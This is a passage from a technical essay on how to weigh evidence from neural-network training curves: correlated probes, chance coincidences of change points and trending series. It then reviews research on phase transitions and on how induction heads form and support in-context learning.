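where $r$ is the typical correlation between their errors. The formula comes from averaging: the mean of $n$ equally correlated measurements is only as precise as the mean of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones. For four probes with $r = 0.8$ it gives 4/3.4, or about 1.2. Together they multiply the odds by less than 4, far short of 81. At this correlation even a thousand probes would count as no more than 1.25.

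The correlation $r$ has to be between the measurements' errors, because the curves of two accurate probes will correlate whenever both track the same real change. Researchers can estimate $r$ from null models, where no real change occurs and any shared jump is therefore a shared error.

Probes that stay flat are also evidence. With the probabilities above, a flat curve has a probability of 0.4 under reorganisation and 0.8 under an artefact, so it halves the odds of a reorganisation. If a researcher tracks twelve independent probes and four of them jump, the total factor is $3^4 \times 0.5^8$, or about 0.32. The full set is therefore evidence against a reorganisation, although the four jumps reported alone would seem to multiply the odds by 81. This calculation is one answer to Stegenga's problem of conflicting evidence, but Stegenga doubts that scientists usually know the probabilities it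 needs. For training probes, null models can supply the probability of a jump without a reorganisation, but the probability of a jump with one is harder to obtain because it requires networks whose internal changes researchers already understand.

Even independent probes cannot separate two explanations that predict the same curves. In the bracket example, suppose a researcher gives an artefact a probability of 80%, and divides the rest equally between head 5 as the cause and an early layer's record of open brackets as a common cause. If both kinds of reorganisation make each probe jump with probability 0.6, then after four independent jumps the probabilities are:

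| Explanation | Before | After four jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | 80% | 5% |
| Head 5 is the cause | 10% | 48% |
| Common cause in an early layer | 10% | 48% |

More probes of this kind would push the probability of an artefact towards zero, but they would never raise the probability that head 5 is the cause above 50%. The researcher needs to intervene during training to distinguish the two remaining explanations, because they predict different results for that intervention.

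### Coincidences in time

A cluster of change points looks unlikely to be chance. If $n$ changes fall at random and independently during training, the probability that all of them lie within some stretch covering a fraction $w$ of the run is

$$n w^{n-1} - (n-1)w^n.$$

Any of the $n$ changes can come first, and the remaining $n-1$ must follow within $w$, which gives the main term, $nw^{n-1}$. The second term, $(n-1)w^n$, corrects for windows that would run past the end of training. For four changes within a tenth of the run, the probability is $4(0.1)^3 - 3(0.1)^4 = 0.0037$, or about 1 in 270.

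The 0.0037 probability that four probes all change within a tenth of training by chance applies only if the researcher chose those four beforehand. Twelve probes contain 495 different sets of four, so the expected number of sets that meet this criterion by chance is 495 × 0.0037, or about 1.8. Because the sets overlap, a chance cluster tends to produce several at once, but the probability of finding at least one is still more than half. A paper that shows the best four curves out of twelve can therefore report a coincidence that looks striking but was likely to occur by chance.

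The assumption that changes are equally likely to fall anywhere in training is also usually wrong, because networks learn fastest at the start and many probes settle early. If all changes happen in the first fifth of training, a tenth of the run is half the available time, and the probability for four preselected probes rises to $4(0.5)^3 - 3(0.5)^4$, or about 0.31. With twelve probes, a cluster is then certain, because one of the two tenths in that first fifth must contain at least six of the changes.

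The width of the stretch matters as much. For the Shakespeare model, the probability that four random changes fall this close together is about 0.0001 with the stretch that Hong and Hong state, but about 0.07 with one that covers all their observations. The scale of the time axis matters too, and neither a linear nor a logarithmic scale is neutral. In a run of 200,000 steps, the stretch between steps 70 and 140 covers 0.035% of a linear axis, which gives a probability of about 2 in 10 billion for four changes. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, the same stretch covers 5.7% of the length, and the probability is about 1 in 1,400.

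A better comparison uses the actual distribution of change points. Researchers can pair one probe's change point with another probe's from a run with a different seed. If the change points in these mixed pairs coincide as often as those in pairs from the same run, a common tendency to change early is enough to explain the match.

### Trends, order and the gaps between checkpoints

Some papers cite a correlation between two whole curves as evidence that the quantities are connected. This is weak evidence when both curves have a trend. For example, a quantity proportional to time and one proportional to time squared have a correlation of 0.97, whatever they measure. In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule discussed such "nonsense correlations", including one of 0.95 between the share of English marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate, both of which had fallen over several decades.

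Unrelated curves can appear related even without a steady trend. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A standard test gave a significant result for about three quarters of the pairs, instead of the intended 5%. The test treats each point as a new observation, but a random walk stays near its last value, so 50 points carry much less information than 50 separate measurements. Training curves have the same property, because each checkpoint's weights start from those of the previous checkpoint.

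Comparing the changes between successive checkpoints, instead of the values, removes much of the problem. If two probes are closely linked, unusually large changes in both should tend to coincide. Even then, a cut in the learning rate can affect the changes in both probes.

The order in which changes appear is more useful for ruling out a cause than for identifying one. A cause cannot come after its effect, but a change that comes first need not be the cause. In the bracket model, the early layer's record might reach head 5 at step 900 and the component that predicts brackets at step 1,000. Head 5 would then change first without contributing to the later change. Differences in sensitivity can also produce an order. If a single internal quantity rises slowly, and one probe responds at 20% of its final value and another at 60%, the first probe will always respond earlier. But if the network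 closes brackets correctly well before head 5's pattern begins to form, the pattern did not cause that success, provided the probe would have detected its beginnings.

Checkpoint spacing limits all such comparisons. If researchers save the network every 1,000 steps, two changes 200 steps apart fall between the same two checkpoints 80% of the time and look simultaneous. Calculating more probes from the same checkpoints does not help, because they all have the same gaps between measurements. Researchers can fix this by repeating the run from the last checkpoint before the changes and saving the network more often.

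### Several order parameters from one matrix

In *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, Liu and Wang (2025) base their claim of a phase transition on several "order parameters". In physics, an order parameter is a quantity that distinguishes one phase from another, as magnetisation does in iron. Liu and Wang trained small three-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image set. At successive training steps, they calculated the correlation $C_{ij}$ between the activities of each pair of neurons $i$ and $j$.

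Liu and Wang measured the overall size of the correlation matrix, $\lVert C\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{ij} C_{ij}^2}$. They also turned the matrix into a graph by connecting each pair of neurons whose correlation exceeded a threshold, and measured the share of connected pairs (the survival probability), the average number of connections per neuron (the mean degree) and an entropy based on the graph's curvature. These three graph measures had "sharp, near-synchronous peaks" near step 100, in line with a sharp shift in $\lVert C\rVert_F$. They conclude that the network goes through a continuous phase transition in how its neurons connect.

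The four measures are far from four independent probes. If $P$ is the share of pairs above the threshold and the graph has $M$ neurons, the mean degree is

$$\langle k\rangle = (M-1)P.$$

Survival probability and mean degree are the same curve on different scales. $\lVert C\rVert_F$ must be large when many pairs are strongly correlated, and the entropy depends on the same connections.

A simple null model can reproduce the agreement. Suppose each neuron's activity is the sum of a signal common to all neurons and its own independent noise, and the common signal accounts for a share $s$ of the variance. Every pair then has a correlation of $s$. If $s$ rises smoothly from 0.4 to 0.6, every pair crosses a threshold of 0.5 at the same moment, and the survival probability jumps from 0 to 1. If $s$ later falls back below 0.5, the connections disappear together. In a real network, correlations would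 differ between pairs and the jump would be less abrupt, but all the measures would still follow $s$.

Liu and Wang found the transition at thresholds from 0.5 to 1.0 and conclude that the threshold did not produce it. Their result makes it unlikely that one particular threshold produced the transition, but the four measures are still not independent. An unusual sample of images would distort the matrix at every threshold, so together the measures provide little more evidence than one would.

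The loss is better additional evidence, because Liu and Wang do not calculate it from the correlation matrix. It falls quickly and smoothly until about step 100, then slowly and with large fluctuations. Accuracy also rises quickly before that point and gradually afterwards, so something about learning probably changes there. However, step 100 is very early in a run of 200,000 steps, and the loss often falls rapidly at the start of training and then more slowly. The end of this first stage could alter both the correlations and the loss without either change causing the other.

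Two further results could help separate these explanations. The transition came earlier at larger learning rates, so researchers could check whether the bend in the loss moves by the same amount. The transition also faded in larger networks, which suggests a network can learn the digits without it. In physics, by contrast, phase transitions usually become sharper as a system grows. Liu and Wang attribute the fading to the larger supply of neurons. They leave the detailed methods to a later publication.

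### A turn in the loss and a turn in the weights

In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) draw a more cautious conclusion from a similar coincidence. They asked how well the recent movement of a network's weights predicts their next movement. One probe, element-wise sign agreement, is the share of weights whose latest change has the same sign as their total change over the next five checkpoints. Random signs would give a value of 0.5, and lower values mean that weights tend to reverse direction.

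Wang and colleagues measured sign agreement in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. In the 70-million-weight model, sign agreement for the weights that form the attention heads' queries, keys and values turned upwards near step 50,000, at about the same time as the smoothed training loss reached its minimum. Sign agreement peaked near step 75,000, after the loss had begun to rise. Wang and colleagues call the match "a retrospective correspondence" and state that it is not evidence that either change caused the other.

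The paper's caution is justified. It tracks sign agreement in four groups of weights, along with other measures across six layers, and the other groups did not turn in the same way. With so many curves, one turn near the loss minimum is not surprising. The checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens of text, and the paper notes that its readings depend on this spacing.

The probe blurs the timing further because its value at step 50,000 uses weights from steps 49,000 to 55,000. A change in how the weights move at step 54,000 can therefore alter the value plotted at 50,000, so sign agreement can seem to turn before the loss does even if the underlying change came later.

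The study also shows how strongly probes can overlap. A second probe measures how much of the next movement lies outside the directions of recent updates, and a third compares the next movement with a forecast based on those updates. Across 30 combinations of image classifier and training method, the typical correlation was −0.74 between the first and second probes and −0.75 between the second and third. These correlations are negative because a high value on the second probe means low predictability. If the first and third probes are as closely related, the effective number of probes is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.75), or 1.2. This is only an illustration, because the correlations were calculated across parts of a network rather than over time, and some of the agreement must reflect real structure that all three probes detect.

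Part of the overlap follows from the mathematics. The forecast can only point in directions that recent updates have covered, so if $f$ is the fraction of the next movement's length that lies outside them, the cosine between forecast and movement cannot exceed $\sqrt{1-f^2}$. With $f = 0.8$, the limit is 0.6. Wang and colleagues treat the agreement between their probes as a sign that the probes capture real structure in the path of the weights. The agreement makes it unlikely that an oddity of one formula explains the results, but a problem with the saved weights would affect all three probes.

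Sign agreement also correlated with two outside measures, at 0.98 with how directly the weights moved and 0.80 with an estimate of how consistent the gradients were. The lower figure is arguably the better evidence, because the gradient estimate shares fewer possible sources of error with sign agreement. It uses the loss, the learning rate and the size of the gradients, whereas the directness of movement is calculated from the same saved weights as sign agreement.

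## Induction heads and the sudden gain in in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues started with a known mechanism, the induction head, whereas Hong and Hong and Liu and Wang could not say which computation inside their networks had changed. They studied in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text in its input to better predict later text, without changing its weights. Early in training, models with more than one layer suddenly get much better at this, and induction heads form at about the same time. Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning, even in large models. They give six arguments, based on 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, and call their evidence "preliminary and indirect".

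### How an induction head copies

Suppose a model reads the random words "river seven blue chair river". If the sequence is repeating, the next word is "seven". Two attention heads in different layers can work together to predict it:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies what it finds there. The activations at "seven" now include the information that "river" came before.
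2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current word, the second "river". Its keys carry the information about preceding words, so the query matches the key at "seven" and the head attends to that position.
3. The induction head copies the word it attends to, which raises the probability of "seven" as the next word.

Once "seven" has appeared, the same steps predict "blue". The two heads can therefore repeat a long passage, even one made of words that never occurred together in the training data.

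A standard one-layer model cannot do this. The attention from one position to another depends only on the tokens at those two positions, but here the attention to "seven" has to depend on the "river" before it. A head in an earlier layer must bring that information to the position of "seven".

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and make the attended token a more likely prediction (copying). Because the tokens are random, a head cannot pass this test by attending to words that usually go together.

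To compute the prefix-matching score, the researchers generated 25 random tokens and repeated the sequence four times. The score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the tokens an induction head should attend to. A perfect induction head would score 1, while a head that attended equally to all earlier tokens would score about 0.03.

They also developed a check, based mainly on the weights, that estimates how strongly a head's query for a token matches a copy of that token passed on by an earlier previous-token head. In small models without MLP layers (the parts of a standard transformer that process each position separately), this estimate agreed well with the prefix-matching score, so an oddity of the random test sequences is unlikely to explain the high scores.

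### Measurements that changed together

The in-context learning score compares the average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Olsson and colleagues subtract the loss at token 50 from the loss at token 500, which gives a negative number if context helps. It is easier to follow with the sign reversed:

$$S = \text{loss}_{50} - \text{loss}_{500}.$$

Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, $S$ rises from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stays there. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token a probability about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, in the geometric average. At 0.15 nats, the ratio is less than 1.2.

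This is a broad measure of in-context learning. Many researchers use the term more narrowly to mean few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task, such as translation, from a few examples in its input. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on a different type of head from induction heads.

Induction heads form in the same window, and the loss curve shows a bump, where the loss falls more steeply than before or after. The models' path on a plot summarising their losses on individual tokens also changes direction, a kind of evidence examined in a later section. The one-layer model shows none of these changes.

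Olsson and colleagues chose the window from the slope of the in-context learning score, so the score was bound to change within it. The other measurements could have changed outside it, but the bump and the change of course are both calculated from token losses, as the score is. If predictions late in the text suddenly improve, the average loss is likely to fall faster too. The strongest agreement is therefore between the score and the prefix-matching measurements, which use attention patterns on random tokens instead of losses on ordinary text.

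The timing can be compared more precisely in the small models than in the large ones. The small models, with one to six layers, trained on about 10 billion tokens, with 200 checkpoints at equal intervals. They changed between roughly 1 and 3 billion tokens, a range that contains about 40 checkpoints. The large models, with up to 13 billion weights, have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, and the number of training steps doubles from one checkpoint to the next. In those with up to 16 layers, the relevant checkpoints are at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the window, and two changes 2 billion tokens apart could look simultaneous.

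Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, and all models with the same dataset received the same examples in the same order. An unusual stretch of data could therefore have triggered the change in every model. They partly address this by training more small models on a dataset of internet books, and these models went through the same change.

The learning rate is another possible trigger. In the small models, the warm-up ended at 1.5 billion tokens, within the range in which the models changed. Olsson and colleagues do not consider the schedule responsible, but the end of the warm-up may have affected the timing. It cannot have caused the change on its own, because the one-layer models had the same warm-up and did not change.

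Olsson and colleagues also looked at which predictions changed, using the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After the transition, the models were better at completing "The Dursleys", which had appeared earlier, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously been followed by "Dursley". Copying explains this decline, whereas general progress would not. They acknowledge that this is only one passage.

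### Making induction heads easier to form

The second argument comes from an experiment on the architecture. In what Olsson and colleagues call a "smeared key" model, each attention head $h$ has an extra adjustable number $\alpha^h$, which mixes the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k^h_{j-1}.$$

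The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model learns $\alpha^h$ during training along with the other weights.

Suppose that $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is 0.1, and that the query for "river" has an attention score of 8 with the ordinary key for "river" and 0 with every other key. In the example sequence, the mixed key at "seven" scores 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, while the mixed key at "river" scores 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Because attention grows exponentially with the score, "seven" receives about 600 times as much attention as "river". A single layer can therefore find the token that followed "river" earlier in the sequence, which previously took two layers.

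If induction heads are the main mechanism, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the transition, and a deeper model may do so earlier than usual. If they are only one of several major mechanisms, part of the gain should come early and the rest at the usual time.

Olsson and colleagues compared one- and two-layer smeared-key models with ordinary models of the same sizes. The one-layer smeared-key model acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. The two-layer model acquired it earlier than its ordinary counterpart, and induction heads formed earlier too. This is much better evidence than co-occurrence, because a single deliberate change to the architecture affected both induction head formation and in-context learning.

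The experiment does not completely isolate induction heads. Smeared keys give a head information about the preceding token, which it could use in other ways, such as attending to any word that follows "the". The result therefore shows only that easier access to the preceding token makes the gain happen earlier. The random-token test makes induction heads the most plausible reason, but ruling out the alternatives would require a third experiment that keeps smeared keys and somehow blocks copying.

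### Removing heads from small models

Olsson and colleagues consider the third argument the strongest. At every checkpoint of the small models, they removed one attention head at a time and measured the effect. They ran the intact model and recorded all its attention patterns, then ran it again with the head's output set to zero while forcing every head to keep its recorded pattern.

In the small models without MLP layers, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. Ablation is easier to interpret in these models because, once the attention patterns are fixed, the final prediction scores are close to a sum of the heads' contributions. Removing one head then subtracts its contribution. MLP layers complicate this because they can combine the outputs of several heads. Even without MLP layers, two heads that do similar work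 can each look unimportant when only one is removed.

An ablation that keeps the recorded attention patterns can also miss the previous-token head's half of the circuit. A previous-token head helps by changing where the induction head attends, and the recorded pattern preserves that help even when the previous-token head is removed. A small effect from removing a previous-token head would therefore not show that the circuit can work without it.

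Removing most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score, which can happen even when the model gets worse. Suppose that an ablation raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.3 at token 50, but only from 2.6 to 2.7 at token 500, where the model can often copy the answer instead. The score then rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A change in the score is therefore an imperfect measure of how much a head contributes.

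A second analysis does not rely on that score. Olsson and colleagues recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed during the transition, and compared these changes with those caused by each ablation. For example, if the transition lowered the loss on "Dursleys" by 2 and raised the loss on "Potter" by 1, an ablation that raised the loss on "Dursleys" by 1.6 and lowered it on "Potter" by 0.8 would undo 80% of the change. Removing induction heads tended to reverse the changes.

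The results had two exceptions. In the six-layer model without MLP layers, a head that was not an induction head developed in the second half of training, and removing it also had an effect similar to reversing the transition. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the in-context learning score from removing the others. Olsson and colleagues could not explain either head.

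They did not ablate heads in the large models because of the computation required. The number of heads grows roughly as the cube root of the number of weights $N$, and each test takes computation proportional to $N$, so testing every head takes computation roughly proportional to $N^{4/3}$. Going from 13 million to 13 billion weights multiplies that computation by about 10,000.

These ablations also cannot establish how the ability developed. Even when repeated at many checkpoints, they show only when the model begins to rely on induction heads, not whether it could have acquired the ability another way. The smeared-key experiment is better evidence about development because it changed what could form during training.

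### From small models to large ones

The remaining arguments are meant to extend the case to models that are too large for a full set of ablations.

The fourth consists of examples from a model with 40 layers and 13 billion weights, in which Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that do more than repeat text literally. One attends to the corresponding words when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. Another works with lines such as "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. When the model has to predict the number, this head directs about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type, compared with about 25% if it attended equally to lines of all four types.

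These heads also pass the test on random tokens, so the same head can both copy literally and match more abstract patterns. This makes it plausible that induction heads contribute to many kinds of in-context learning. But Olsson and colleagues selected a few striking examples from the model's 1,600 attention heads, so the examples do not show how common such heads are or how much of the model's in-context learning they provide.

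The fifth argument is that the mechanism should produce in-context learning. An induction head uses the earlier text as a set of examples and copies what followed the closest match. Longer text provides more examples and likely a better match. If a head matched meanings instead of exact tokens, the same procedure could explain the translation example.

An analysis of the weights supports this argument for very small models. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues see only one other possible cause of the gain, simple copying heads that do not check the preceding token. One-layer models also have these heads but do not show the large gain. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported testing the mechanism in similar two-layer models. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with an exact rule preserved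 99% of that head's contribution to lowering the loss. For the induction head, a simple matching rule preserved about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens preserved another 10%. The known mechanism therefore explains most of the induction head's contribution in these models, but about a quarter remained unexplained.

The mechanism can also differ between models. Olsson and colleagues found signs that induction heads can form in a second way in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. An early head finds a previous copy of the current token and records its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. Both mechanisms can pass the same random-token test, so a high prefix-matching score does not by itself identify the circuit.

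The last argument is continuity between small and large models. Their curves are similar, including the same sharp gain in in-context learning and the formation of induction heads, so the simplest assumption is that the mechanism is the same. Olsson and colleagues advise caution, because large models sometimes behave very differently from small ones.

They grade each argument separately for the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning and for the claim that these heads provide most of it. The table gives the grades for the stronger claim. A dash means no grade was given.

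| Argument | Small, without MLP layers | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation | Strong | Medium | – |
| Examples of generality | – | – | Plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Weak | – | – |
| Continuity across sizes | – | – | Analogy |

The evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, is good at every model size. Ablation is strong evidence in both groups of small models, and the mechanism is strong evidence in small models and medium evidence in large ones.

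The evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning in large models is much weaker. Its highest grade is "medium", for co-occurrence. That grade seems generous, because the large models have so few checkpoints in the window when in-context learning suddenly improves, and because co-occurrence cannot rule out a common cause.

### Learning to combine layers

Olsson and colleagues themselves suggest that the common cause is the model learning, at this point in training, to combine heads in different layers. Large models have more heads, so they can form more such combinations. In a large model, for example, the transition might add 0.25 nats of in-context learning, with 0.10 from induction heads and 0.15 from other combinations. The induction heads would still appear exactly when the score rose.

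Both explanations predict a simultaneous change, and no change in a one-layer model, so co-occurrence does not help choose between them. Neither does continuity, because models of every size could learn to combine layers at a similar point in training. The examples of translation and pattern matching show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, which leaves less for other mechanisms to explain, but they do not show how much less.

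The smeared-key experiment is more informative. With smeared keys, even a one-layer model went through the transition, although it has only one attention layer and so can't combine layers. So a model can make the gain without learning to combine layers if it has another way to use the preceding token. But in an ordinary deep model, induction heads might still form at the same time as other useful combinations of layers.

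If other combinations produced most of the gain, ablating the induction heads should leave most of it in place. In small models without MLP layers, the induction heads accounted for almost all of the gain, which is strong evidence against that alternative in those models. The evidence is weaker for small models with MLP layers, and nobody had run the test on the large models. The common-cause explanation therefore remains open for the large models, to which Olsson and colleagues most wanted to extend their claim.

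More precise timing would not necessarily resolve this. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a two-layer model to copy and found that the match between the first layer's output and the second layer's input rose sharply just as the model learned the copying rule. Forming an induction head is one case of learning to combine layers, so the two changes should coincide under either explanation. A better test would remove the induction heads from a large model shortly after the transition, separately remove other heads that depend on earlier layers, and compare the losses. Training a large model while discouraging copying would address the question of development. Later experiments, discussed in the next section, did something close to this.

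### A constant score and a changing mechanism

After the transition, the in-context learning score stays near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and it is about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion weights. The score is a difference between two losses, so it can stay constant while both of them change. The similar scores therefore don't establish that the same mechanism is at work throughout.

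Suppose the loss just after the transition is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, and by the end of training these have fallen to 2.4 and 2.0. The score is 0.4 nats both times. But by the end of training the model predicts better from a short context, so it already gets many of the easier tokens right by position 50. The later 0.4 nats must come from a different, probably harder, set of predictions. Copying might account for most of the original gain but much less of the later one.

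Olsson and colleagues found a similar pattern across model sizes. Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, large and small models improve by similar amounts. The score also stayed roughly constant when they used positions other than 50 and 500. They could not explain why the greater ability of large models and the greater difficulty of the remaining predictions balance so closely.

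Mechanisms can also replace one another. If induction heads provide 0.35 nats after the transition and 0.15 at the end, while other heads go from 0.05 to 0.25, the total remains 0.4 nats. Only repeated ablations would reveal the exchange. Olsson and colleagues have such ablations for small models without MLP layers, and the results point to the same kind of head throughout, although those runs ended at about 10 billion tokens. They have no comparable evidence for the large models, and they consider their case stronger for the transition than for the end of training.

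A network can keep the same type of mechanism while the components that implement it change. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found that the ability to copy repeated tokens appeared early and remained in three models with about a billion active weights. But of the heads in either the first or the final set of induction heads, only about a third were in both.

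## Later experiments on how induction heads form

Only one of Olsson and colleagues' six arguments, the smeared-key experiment, involved changing what a model could form during training. Later researchers intervened in training more precisely, and some derived formulas for when an induction head should appear. Others questioned whether induction heads produce the ability most researchers call in-context learning.

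### Holding part of the circuit fixed

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a task that requires copying. Each input shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeats one of the characters. The model has to give that character's label. The labels are random in every input, so memorising them doesn't help. The transformers have two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers.

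The model first learns to choose between the two labels in the input, which gives an accuracy of 50% and a loss of about 0.69. The loss plateaus there, then drops abruptly almost to zero as induction heads form in the second layer.

To find out what causes the plateau and the drop, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. From the first step of training, they replaced some activations with the values that a perfect version of one part of the circuit would produce, while the rest of the network learned as usual. For example, they forced a first-layer head to put all its attention on the preceding token. Clamping is more direct than the penalty Chen and colleagues added to BERT's loss.

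A toy model shows why clamping is informative. Suppose a network has to learn three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ whose product should be 1, with a loss of $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc).$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, $a$ grows at a rate of only about 0.01, because increasing $a$ barely lowers the loss while $b$ and $c$ are small. The same is true of $b$ and $c$, so the loss stays almost flat until all three have grown, and then drops quickly. If a researcher clamps $b$ and $c$ at 1, $a$ starts growing at a rate of 0.9 and the loss falls smoothly from the start. So if a plateau and a drop remain after clamping, the parts still being learned probably depend on one another.

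Singh and colleagues applied this reasoning to a network with only one active head in its second layer:

| Clamped throughout training | Still to be learned | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| Whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
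| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

They conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the drop. One carries forward information about the preceding token, one matches the current character to its earlier occurrence, and one copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers had focused on matching and often assumed that copying was easy.

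Experiments that varied the training data support this division. The loss dropped later when Singh and colleagues used more characters or more labels. With the other subcircuits clamped, more characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. The two delays therefore had different causes, although they look alike in the loss curve.

### Why ablation would have missed this

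Ablating the finished model gave misleading results about its second-layer heads. Removing any one of them had almost no effect, and removing even the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Yet the strongest head could reach 98% accuracy alone, and the other heads could reach about the same without it. Singh and colleagues also trained eight models, each with a different single second-layer head active. All eight learned the task, but later than the full model, so the extra heads made learning faster even though the finished model barely needed them.

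Repeating such tests at every checkpoint does not solve the problem. Singh and colleagues supplied perfect matching at each checkpoint of an ordinary run, measured the remaining loss and found that copying improved abruptly. When they instead clamped matching, supplying it perfectly throughout training, copying improved smoothly. The results differ because the weights responsible for copying receive little useful gradient in an ordinary run until matching begins to work. The checkpoint tests measured how well the network could copy at each point in that run, but only clamping showed how copying would have developed if matching had already been in place.

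Clamping also has side effects. Clamping the whole previous-token step makes the task easier, because it separates two kinds of information that the network would normally have to disentangle. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the preceding token slowed learning severely, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying. The evidence that the subcircuits slow one another down is strong for this small network, but it does not show that the drop in loss in large language models has the same cause.

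### Predicting when the head will form

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a similar task mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. The input contains $N$ pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items again. Their simplified transformer has two attention layers with one head each and keeps the layers' outputs separate instead of adding them together. It has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of the vectors that represent items and labels, so $D = 64$ gives 114,688.

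Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the value of $D$. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible inputs, and that rotating the item and label vectors, or the vectors that mark positions, does not change how likely they are. Such rotations then also leave the average gradient unchanged. A square matrix that no rotation or reflection changes must be a multiple of the identity matrix, so one number describes it. By similar arguments, every block of the weights is either zero or described by one or two numbers, 19 in total.

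In their experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label that follows its earlier occurrence.
- $\gamma$ makes the model output that label.

These numbers closely resemble the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues found by clamping. When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 numbers at zero, the induction head formed in almost the same way but slightly sooner.

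With some further assumptions, they proved that $\gamma$ always grows first, then $\beta$ and finally $\alpha$. Before training, attention is spread evenly over the context, so the correct label makes up only about $1/N$ of what the model retrieves. The gradient for $\gamma$ is therefore weak, and $\gamma$ takes time proportional to $N$ to emerge. The gradient for $\beta$ is weaker still, about $1/N^2$, because it also depends on the untrained first layer, which provides little information about each label's item. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are in place, $\alpha$ follows quickly. The total time is thus proportional to $N^2$ for long contexts, so doubling the context makes the induction head take about four times as long to form. Their simulations agreed with these results.

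If the change depends on the gradients that Muşat and colleagues calculated, doubling the context should make it come four times as late, whereas a change triggered by the end of a warm-up at a fixed step would keep the same timing. A correct prediction doesn't prove the mechanism, since another mechanism could give the same formula, but it rules out many alternatives that fit a single training run equally well.

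The formula does not carry over to ordinary language models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on web text with different batch sizes $B$ (the number of texts per update) and context lengths $C$. They fitted the number of updates before induction heads began to form:

$$U = e^{13.26}\,B^{-0.37}\,C^{-0.62}.$$

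Doubling the context reduces the number of updates by about 35% but increases the number of tokens by 30%, because each update uses twice as many tokens. Model size made no significant difference. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, partly because the number of tokens is $U \times B \times C$ and both values use the same $B$ and $C$.

Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another synthetic task. A longer context makes it harder to find the right earlier token, but in ordinary text it also provides more predictions per update and more repeated word pairs. The model that Muşat and colleagues studied makes one prediction per input regardless of length, so a longer context only makes its task harder.

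### A plateau followed by a cliff

Muşat and colleagues explained how long an induction head takes to form. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, also explained why the loss stays flat and then drops sharply. They trained transformers on sequences of ten symbols generated by Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Different sequences came from different chains. A transformer trained on many chains first predicts each symbol from its overall frequency in the sequence. Later, it abruptly starts using an induction head that averages over what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

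Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a much smaller model in which two parameters drive this transition. One, $\delta$, measures how strongly the first layer attends to the preceding symbol. The other, $\beta$, measures how strongly the second layer attends to positions that followed an earlier copy of the current symbol. Neither helps much without the other, so the loss is nearly flat when both are close to zero. Weak statistical patterns in the data nevertheless push both upwards:

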